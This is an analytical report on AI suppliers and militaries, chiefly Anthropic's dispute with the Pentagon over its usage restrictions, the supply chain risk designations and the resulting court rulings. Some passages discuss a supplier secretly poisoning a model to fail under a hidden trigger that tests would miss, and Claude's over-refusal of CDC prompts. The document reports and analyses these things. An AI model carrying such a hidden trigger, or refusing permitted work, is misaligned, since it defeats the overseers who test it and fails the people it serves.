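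Critics thought Microsoft had done too little. Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups called on it to suspend any business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, alleging that the processing of the calls had facilitated war crimes. A European regulator can in principle demand access to personal data that a company has chosen not to inspect. That would make it a stronger check than the company's own review, provided it gained access before the customer moved the data elsewhere.

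### The replacement argument

According to the replacement argument, refusing is pointless or harmful because a less careful developer will do the work instead. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a well-known version in *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George declines, the job will go to someone without scruples who will probably pursue it with more zeal.

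Utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever has the best overall consequences, implies that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer, and he was even more troubled that a utilitarian would find it obvious.

To examine the argument with invented numbers, suppose that a military system has a 2 per cent chance of causing serious harm if a careful supplier runs it with safeguards, and 4 per cent if a careless supplier runs it without them. If the careful supplier refuses, there is a 90 per cent chance that the careless one takes over and a 10 per cent chance that nobody does, so the system doesn't exist and causes no harm.

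| The careful supplier's choice | Calculation | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, with safeguards | 2% | 2% |
| Refuse | (90% × 4%) + (10% × 0%) | 3.6% |
| Stay after the safeguards are gone | 4% | 4% |

On these numbers, the careful supplier should stay as long as its safeguards work, because refusing would raise the chance of harm from 2 to 3.6 per cent. But once the customer removes them, the supplier is no safer than its careless rival, and staying is worse than leaving. The replacement argument therefore supports working with an armed force on conditions, but not on whatever conditions the armed force proposes.

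The answer also depends on how likely replacement is. When replacement is 50 per cent likely, refusing gives a 2 per cent chance of harm, which is half of 4 per cent. If replacement is less likely than that, the careful supplier does better to refuse, even though its safeguards work.

A supplier rarely knows in advance whether its safeguards will last. Suppose it must commit now and cannot leave later. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the customer will remove the safeguards at the start, staying carries a 3 per cent chance of harm, which is still better than refusing. Staying becomes the worse choice only if the chance of removal rises above 80 per cent. The supplier can use this threshold only if it can estimate that chance. A supplier that can leave later is in a better position, provided it can tell when the safeguards have been removed.

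### What the sum leaves out

The calculation does not account for delay. If a substitute needs two years to take over a system that would have run for ten, and the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, the substitute's figure falls from 4 per cent to 3.2 and the figure for refusing falls from 3.6 to about 2.9. A delay may also give legislators time to write rules or testers time to find faults. But it has a downside if the system would have done good. Analysts without Maven still choose targets from video, and a tired analyst can miss a child in the picture. If such mistakes count as harm, the zero in the table is too low.

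The quality of the substitute matters just as much, and the claim that it would be less careful needs evidence. If the new supplier is as careful as the old one, refusing gives 90 per cent of 2 per cent, or 1.8 per cent, which is slightly better than staying. Refusing may then achieve very little, but it does no damage. A substitute can also be careful but incompetent. Its software might mislabel more vehicles, which could kill people, or work so badly that soldiers switch it off.

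A public refusal might persuade rivals to insist on the same limits, or they might simply learn from it that a contract is available. If nine rivals could do the work and each independently has a 23 per cent chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one accepts is about 90 per cent. If the refusal halves each rival's chance of accepting, the chance of replacement falls only to about two-thirds, and staying with working safeguards remains the better choice. A refusal therefore has to influence rivals a great deal before it changes the result. But part of that 90 per cent comes from the replacement argument itself, since suppliers that accept the work because they expect others to accept it help make the prediction true.

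Williams considered effects of this kind and thought, reasonably, that they made no difference to George, who was too obscure to set a precedent. But thousands of engineers and every competing cloud company could watch what Google and Microsoft did, so the influence of their decisions deserves some weight.

Williams's main objection, in *Against Utilitarianism*, is about integrity. He argues that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If the keen chemist makes a better nerve agent, it is he who has made it, not George. The utilitarian calculation treats the two men's work as interchangeable routes to an outcome, so George only has to choose whichever does less harm.

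Williams saw that counting George's misery in the job as a reason against taking it doesn't account for integrity. A utilitarian who thinks that taking the job is right will call George's guilt irrational and give it little or no weight, and may accuse him of refusing out of squeamishness while others suffer for it. That accusation has some force when the difference in outcomes is large. But if people had no special responsibility for their own acts, an employer could get anyone to do almost anything by having a worse candidate ready to take the job.

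Integrity is easier to attribute to people than to companies. George is more like the Google employees who resigned than like Google, which has shareholders and can replace its chief executive. The replacement argument usually describes the consequences better when an employee leaves than when a company does, because a large firm can hire another engineer. But it is a worse guide to what the employee should do, because that depends on what he or she will spend years helping to build.

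### Testing the argument on Google and Microsoft

Maven supports the prediction that someone else will do the work. Microsoft had started work on it by 2019, the year Google's contract was due to end, and Palantir was involved by December 2019. Google's departure may have slowed the project, but it didn't prevent the system that Google's employees feared.

There is much less evidence that leaving made things worse. For that to be true, Google would have to have been more careful than its successors and had enough control over the system for its care to affect the outcome. The system has become far more lethal since 2018, but that is because of what the Pentagon wanted and eight years of technical progress, and Google might well have built the same thing. Google's 2025 policy change also weakens the case for staying, because a supplier that can drop its own limits may not remain the more careful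 one for the life of the programme.

Google's refusal did little to restrain other suppliers, as far as the public can see. Microsoft and Amazon took on related work without publicity, and Google eventually returned to such work. The refusal saved nobody from a strike, but it did let Google's staff avoid working on Maven for some years, and Williams would have given that some moral weight.

Google was also easier to replace in 2018 than a Maven supplier would be now, because Maven was then a young project with unreliable software. According to the document that Poulson quotes, the Pentagon later justified buying the Maven Smart System from Palantir without competition by saying that rival products would need dozens or even hundreds of additional data connections. A supplier this hard to replace has more power to insist on limits than Google had when it left, but it also has more to lose by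 using that power, and the armed force has more reason to fear it.

Microsoft fits a different row of the table. It looked like the careful supplier because its terms prohibited mass surveillance, but if the journalists' account is right, those terms had no effect on Unit 8200 and Microsoft was supplying the service without a working safeguard. Leaving is then the better choice, at 3.6 per cent against 4 for staying. If replacement is certain, however, both figures are 4 per cent and leaving makes no difference. That may be close to what happened, since storage is a standard product and the unit apparently moved its data in days.

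The calculation would then leave out almost all the reasons for cutting off the service. Microsoft stopped taking part in something its own terms prohibited, and other customers learned that it would sometimes enforce those terms. But Microsoft faced this choice only because people with inside knowledge had talked to reporters. For several years before that, it could have done the same calculation and wrongly concluded that it should stay because its safeguard was working.

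## Anthropic's two restrictions and who could check them

Microsoft's terms failed for years before journalists found people willing to talk. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were just as hard to check, but that dispute began over whether two restrictions could stay in the contract, not over an alleged breach. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose Anthropic ruled out. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon dismissed the restrictions as red herrings.

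The fullest record is the 27 August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court ruled without a trial because it found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. Many of those facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff.

### From first use to designation

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

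Throughout this period Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The policy was otherwise looser than the one for commercial customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude as reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified systems.

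In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording from 4 December until 4 March.

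On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memo on AI strategy, which had a subsection rejecting "Utopian Idealism", he instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, Michael could hardly let Anthropic keep its restrictions without departing from the policy. The argument was also becoming public. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

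Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but added that many other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security and designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

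Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company could not "in good conscience" give the access requested. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording and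 said, "I think we are very close here." Two courts have since reached opposite results on the two designations.

### The safeguards on Claude Gov

The first safeguard is training. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to work with classified material that the commercial version might refuse to handle. But training can only shape how a model responds to the text it receives. An analyst writing a summary could send Claude a batch of sensor reports and ask which ones describe military vehicles, and a program that steers an armed drone could send the same request. A well-trained model might refuse if the request mentioned the drone, but the customer doesn't have to mention it.

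Training a model to refuse more often would also block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although the district court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence.

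The second safeguard, the monitor, records risk scores but cannot block prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores, so the monitor helps only if someone on the customer's side reads them and acts. The scores also have the same weakness as trained refusals, because the sensor request looks equally harmless no matter which user sends it.

Of the three, only the usage policy states the two restrictions outright, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. The companies whose platforms carried Claude agreed to the policy, so Anthropic might have to learn of a breach from a partner that wants to keep the Pentagon's business.

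| | Anthropic | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| **See** | How it trained the model and how the model performed in its own tests, but not the Pentagon's prompts or the monitor's risk scores | Its own prompts, Claude's answers and what people did with them, but not the model's reasons for an answer |
| **Change** | The next model, by training a complete replacement, but not a model already in use | Which model to install, when to replace or remove it, and what to connect it to |
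| **Test** | Any model before delivery, but not the way the Pentagon used it | Every new model before operational use, alongside separate tests by cloud providers |

Most of the table's information about access and testing comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He had an interest in showing that his company could not interfere with military systems. But the government did not rebut him in the California case, and it relied on his description of the Pentagon's tests in its own arguments. The lack of a rebuttal is some evidence for his account, because the Pentagon runs the networks and is well placed to find a hidden connection to Anthropic. The Pentagon had also started an audit of the Anthropic technology it already used, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

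The facts were more contested in the Washington case. In a new declaration, Michael said that Anthropic could affect its models even after delivery and mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that such engineers would have access only if the Pentagon granted it, and would work under Pentagon supervision. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government eventually abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The two sides ended up close on this point, though an unrebutted declaration is still weaker evidence than an independent inspection.

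### Why Anthropic kept the restrictions

Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. It said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, and that a mistake could contribute to the deaths of American troops or civilians. Language models can act on mistaken judgements picked up from their training data, and the danger grows when they act with little or no supervision. Parnas had objected to missile defence on similar grounds, but he thought nobody could ever run the test that would justify trusting it. Anthropic's objection was based on what Claude could do at the time, so a better model with better test results might remove it.

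Anthropic justified the surveillance restriction mainly by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records about where people travel, what they buy and whom they call. When reading them all required thousands of analysts, the expense protected most people's privacy. A model could cheaply combine the records into a profile of each person without anyone breaking a law. An "any lawful use" clause does not address this concern, because the concern is that the law allows too much. Anthropic also raised a reliability concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

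In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. This explanation fits the weapons restriction better than the surveillance one. Knowing a model well helps a company judge whether the model can tell a soldier from a farmer, but deciding that Congress has left a gap in surveillance law is a political judgement that a software company has no special authority to make. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had set up the company, a reason that did not depend on expertise.

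### Why the Pentagon would not accept them

The Pentagon's first argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws, and the armed forces answer to both. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" having a say in what the military does, and Michael's memo complained of terms that would bind the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can change it, and voters can remove members who refuse to, but they cannot remove Amodei. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* includes a statement by Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems.

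Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon's supporters claim that either side must do business with the other. The America First Policy Institute, which sided with the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its work (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). It objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses once the armed forces depend on its product. A commander who has built plans around a tool needs to know that it will still be available halfway through an operation.

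Michael put this fear more strongly in his memo, writing that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained in a later declaration that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at that meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role and says it proposed contract wording that disclaimed any operational veto. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any limit on operational decisions other than the usage policy.

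Both descriptions of the telephone offer could be sincere. Anthropic could see an exception as loosening an otherwise absolute ban. But if enemy aircraft were a minute from a base and only an automated defence could respond in time, the base commander could not spend that minute trying to reach an executive. Such a procedure could work for a decision that takes days, but it would fail in a sudden attack, which is when the Pentagon would most want an autonomous weapon.

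The Pentagon's other example was a question that, according to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked one of its software vendors about the use of Claude in an operation. The record before the California court did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the law or morality. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it. The question still alarmed both the Pentagon and the vendor and raised doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working, according to a passage from the appeals court's opinion quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*.

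The government's account of how Anthropic might interfere with the military's use of Claude changed during the case. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, meaning train it to fail or refuse in ways that tests would miss. It also argued that real-time access had never been its true concern.

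The later argument is better, because testing cannot rule out rare behaviour. If a model fails on one in 10,000 of the requests soldiers send it, testers who try 1,000 of them at random have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. They would need roughly 30,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the model fails only when a request contains a secret phrase, random testing will almost certainly miss the failure. The Pentagon tests models on the tasks it plans to give them, which helps against ordinary faults but much less against deliberate concealment.

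But a supplier that accepted every Pentagon term could poison a model just as easily, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon could no longer trust it. Anthropic answered that a real saboteur would have signed the contract and kept quiet. This is a good reply to the charge of sabotage, but it doesn't fully address a milder worry. A company that sincerely thinks a use is wrong might openly train the next model to refuse it, and consider this responsible design. The appeals court's majority, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), noted Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". The Pentagon has a partial remedy, since it decides whether to install each new model and can keep the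 old one if the new one refuses too much.

### What a limit does when its author cannot observe it

The two restrictions could neither prevent a forbidden use nor reveal one. Anthropic had no evidence to give its customers and staff that the Pentagon was following them. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation, but this proves little, because Anthropic could not see the operations. The Pentagon was in a much better position to name such a case, but its lawyers kept citing the CDC's trouble with the commercial model, which had nothing to do with either restriction.

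A contract term can still influence a customer that takes its contracts seriously. A Pentagon lawyer reviewing a plan to put Claude in an autonomous weapon would find the prohibition and have to object. The officer in charge could then seek an exception, break the terms or choose another company's model, which would usually be easiest. The restriction was therefore more likely to keep Claude out of such a weapon than to stop the Pentagon from building one. The Pentagon's complaint about a veto also makes most sense if it expected its own people to obey the terms, because Anthropic had no way to intervene during an operation if they didn't.

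Written limits also help insiders who notice a breach. Microsoft could act against Unit 8200 because Microsoft's terms prohibited the storage that the journalists' sources described. A contractor's engineer who saw Claude choosing targets without human approval could likewise point to a specific prohibition. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the engineer would have to show that the use was illegal, which is much harder, especially if the law has the gaps Anthropic described.

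The restrictions were also useful to Anthropic as a warning. The company could not have seen the Pentagon violate them, but it would know about any request to delete them. If it had agreed to such a request, it would have lost the only promise it had about these uses, and it would have had no further warning from later events on the network. This makes the refusal easier to understand, even though the Pentagon said it had no plans for either use.

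A company that cannot observe how its product is used has to ask, and the Pentagon treated an executive's question as evidence of danger. An agreed channel for such questions might have served both sides better. A cleared official outside the chain of command, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, could read a sample of the risk scores and prompts afterwards and tell Anthropic only whether the military had followed the terms. Nobody would have to call a supplier during an attack, and Anthropic would learn no operational secrets. The official would also have to inspect how the military had connected Claude to other systems, since no one could tell from the prompts alone whether a person approved each strike. But the Pentagon would have to consent, and since January 2026 its policy had been to keep restrictions like Anthropic's out of its AI contracts.

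## Can a government penalise or compel a supplier that refuses?

The Pentagon could have responded to Anthropic's refusal by buying AI from another company. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her order that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her rulings never required it to keep using Claude.

The dispute is about what the government did beyond that. A supplier whose contract ends can still bid for the next one. To bar it from future work, an agency normally uses debarment, which gives the company notice of the accusations and a chance to answer them. A supply chain risk designation skips that procedure. Anthropic also lost its customers in other federal agencies because of Trump's order, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company. Taken literally, his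 instruction would have forced a firm that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to answer customers' emails to give up either Claude or its Army sales. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this boycott.

Anthropic estimated in its own declarations that, if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. It also said that more than 100 corporate customers had raised doubts about doing business with it, and that one partner had switched to a rival's model for Food and Drug Administration work unrelated to defence. The government answered that the company had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures in March.

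### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth made two designations under two statutes, and they define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | A Pentagon statute from a 2011 defence law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who might cause the harm** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What that person might do** | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
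| **Court** | Federal district court in California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| **Result** | Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the Washington appeals court. Anthropic therefore had to split its case between two courts, neither of which was reviewing the other's decisions. It filed both parts on 9 March 2026.

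The courts differed from the start. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They postponed ruling on the legal merits.

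### The California ruling

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, rested on free speech, fair procedure and the meaning of the statute.

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for what it says on public matters. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties, but the government could still win by showing that it would have imposed them without that speech. Lin found the motive in the officials' statements. Hegseth had announced the designation in a post that accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his risk memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

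The government argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work and praised its product. She also cited the government lawyers' claim that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. If so, she reasoned, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, so the refusal to sign could not explain the designation. This argument is not conclusive, because officials might have taken the refusal as a sign of how Anthropic would behave later, even under a signed contract.

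Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that this leniency did not apply to a government-wide ban combined with a boycott, and that Anthropic would win even if it did. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unlawful to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

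The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for public contracts. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued. Lin thought earlier notice would have mattered because Michael's memo relied heavily on the idea that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, which the company could easily have corrected. She saw no emergency that justified skipping notice, since the Pentagon decided when to install any new model.

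Lin held that Section 3252 targets "covert acts or hacks", not a supplier's open position on contract terms. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The statute also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters to the committees did not discuss any. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead, one working day after Hegseth had publicly announced its conclusion.

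The government's later conduct also cast doubt on its fears. According to news reports in the court's record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. Officials had no evidence explaining why they would seek such work from a company they suspected of sabotage.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

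### The appeals court ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result on 25 September. On the central question, Katsas held that a company "manipulates" its product when it openly trains it to refuse certain tasks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so that a supplier's reasons do not matter. RedState, a conservative outlet that favours the ruling, quotes Katsas in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) as accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". He nevertheless called its manipulation of Claude a "certainty", though the statute requires only a risk.

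The wording gives this reading some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law and attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. A person can also extract data without meaning harm. The reading makes practical sense too, because a soldier whose air defence fails is in the same danger whether the supplier was a spy or a conscientious engineer. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

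The majority based this worry partly on its finding that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to RedState, Anthropic itself had put press reports in the record that identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

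National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises the majority's answers to Anthropic's other arguments. The majority held that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of checking every system that used Claude and deciding which uses were safe, given the delay and cost of such a review. The judges doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic's reputation more than an ordinary termination on the same grounds would have, and noted that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. They thought it was fair to let Anthropic contest the decision afterwards when the government needed to act quickly. On free speech, they found the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

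It is unclear where the majority's reading stops. A drone maker whose aircraft will not take off near airports has also shaped how its product operates. National Law Review gives the examples of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay and an app developer that can send out updates. All the leading AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on this reading all of them "manipulate" their products. The statute still requires the Pentagon to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But if courts readily accept those findings, whether a supplier is treated as a security risk may depend mainly on whether the Pentagon objects to its limits.

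### Judge Henderson's dissent

Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and no adequate support for the Pentagon's finding of risk. In her dissent, she argued that the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. When a law lists several things and ends with a general phrase, courts often read the phrase as covering only things of the same kind. For example, if a by-law made it an offence to "smash, deface or otherwise alter" a bus shelter, few people would apply it to a worker repainting the shelter. Henderson similarly read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malicious functions named before it.

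She was also concerned about the bargaining power that the ruling gives the Pentagon. MeriTalk quotes her warning that a contractor whose restrictions the Pentagon dislikes must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress had this in mind when it passed a law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes in its summary that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the statutory definition, but this appears to be an error because it contradicts her quoted words and her vote.

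### What the wording explains and what it does not

The results under the two statutes are compatible. The appeals court accepted that Lin had reasonably found that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the 2018 law did not require one. A company can therefore be a supply chain risk under that law without being an adversary under the other statute.

This does not explain why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's reasons, since Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations. Lin found that he was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas and Rao found that he was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Both courts cited the Pentagon's continued negotiations, but at different points. The appeals court noted that the Pentagon kept seeking a deal after Anthropic had published articles calling for limits on AI, which suggests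 that advocacy alone had not provoked it. Lin noted that Michael was still seeking a deal the day after the designation, which suggests that officials did not really fear sabotage.

Both inferences could be right. Officials may have tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, lost patience when it refused them in public, and never seriously expected it to sabotage anything. The constitutional question would then depend on whether a public refusal is speech or a negotiating move, and Amodei's statement of 26 February was both.

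The courts also described Anthropic's technical power differently. Lin accepted that the company could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. Katsas described it as "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Timing explains part of the difference, because new training can affect only the next model. Still, the Pentagon's case would be stronger if it could cite a military task that Claude Gov had refused, and not just the CDC's trouble with the commercial version.

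Both rulings are in effect for now. The appeals court's decision keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, while Lin's ruling removes the wider ban and the boycott. According to National Law Review, the exclusion reaches contractors through a clause that bars the use of Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract". The clause plainly covers a targeting program built on Claude, but it is unclear whether it covers a payroll system that contains Claude and pays the staff who write that program. Some contractors may drop Anthropic completely to be safe, which would bring back part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

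### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also argued that the ruling ignored the statute's notice requirements, conflicted with the court's own precedents on fair procedure and overlooked evidence of retaliation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described a different kind of threat.

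The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the petition (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government told the court that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept if the ruling also covers suppliers who can send out a software update.

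The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. A rehearing would not decide the California case, which belongs to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. The government had already appealed Lin's temporary order there, and both sides had agreed to wait for the Washington ruling. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal her final ruling too.

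### What the Defense Production Act could compel

A designation excludes a supplier, whereas the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use in February, would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying its software. Lin thought this threat undermined the designation because it treated Claude as essential to national security rather than a danger to it. A product can be both, since an army may depend on a supplier it distrusts, but compelling a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software makes little sense as a way to prevent sabotage.

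Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of it periodically. Its main power lets the president require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and give it priority over other orders. The government could tell a steel mill with a full order book to roll plate for warships first, and the Act would protect the mill if its other customers sued over late deliveries. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government could not use it to order an individual engineer to work on a weapon.

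How far this applies to a company like Anthropic depends on what the government orders. The government could most easily defend an order to keep supplying Claude Gov on the existing terms, because Anthropic already sold it on those terms. But that order would leave both restrictions in place.

An order to supply the same model without the restrictions is more doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are such terms, because its policy for the Pentagon had always contained them. The government could answer that the phrase refers to ordinary commercial matters, such as price. Anthropic's reading has the awkward result that the steel mill could escape an order by adopting a standard term against warships. The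 government's reading is also awkward, because a law about who gets served first would then let the government decide what a buyer may do with the goods. If the government won this argument, it would get most of what it wanted, since only the usage policy contained the two restrictions.

An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would require the broadest reading of the Act. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and Anthropic does not sell a model trained for autonomous attack. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services is broad enough to include developing critical technology, and that Anthropic had already trained a version of Claude for classified material. Anthropic might then claim that an order about what its model will and won't say compels speech, an argument courts have barely tested.

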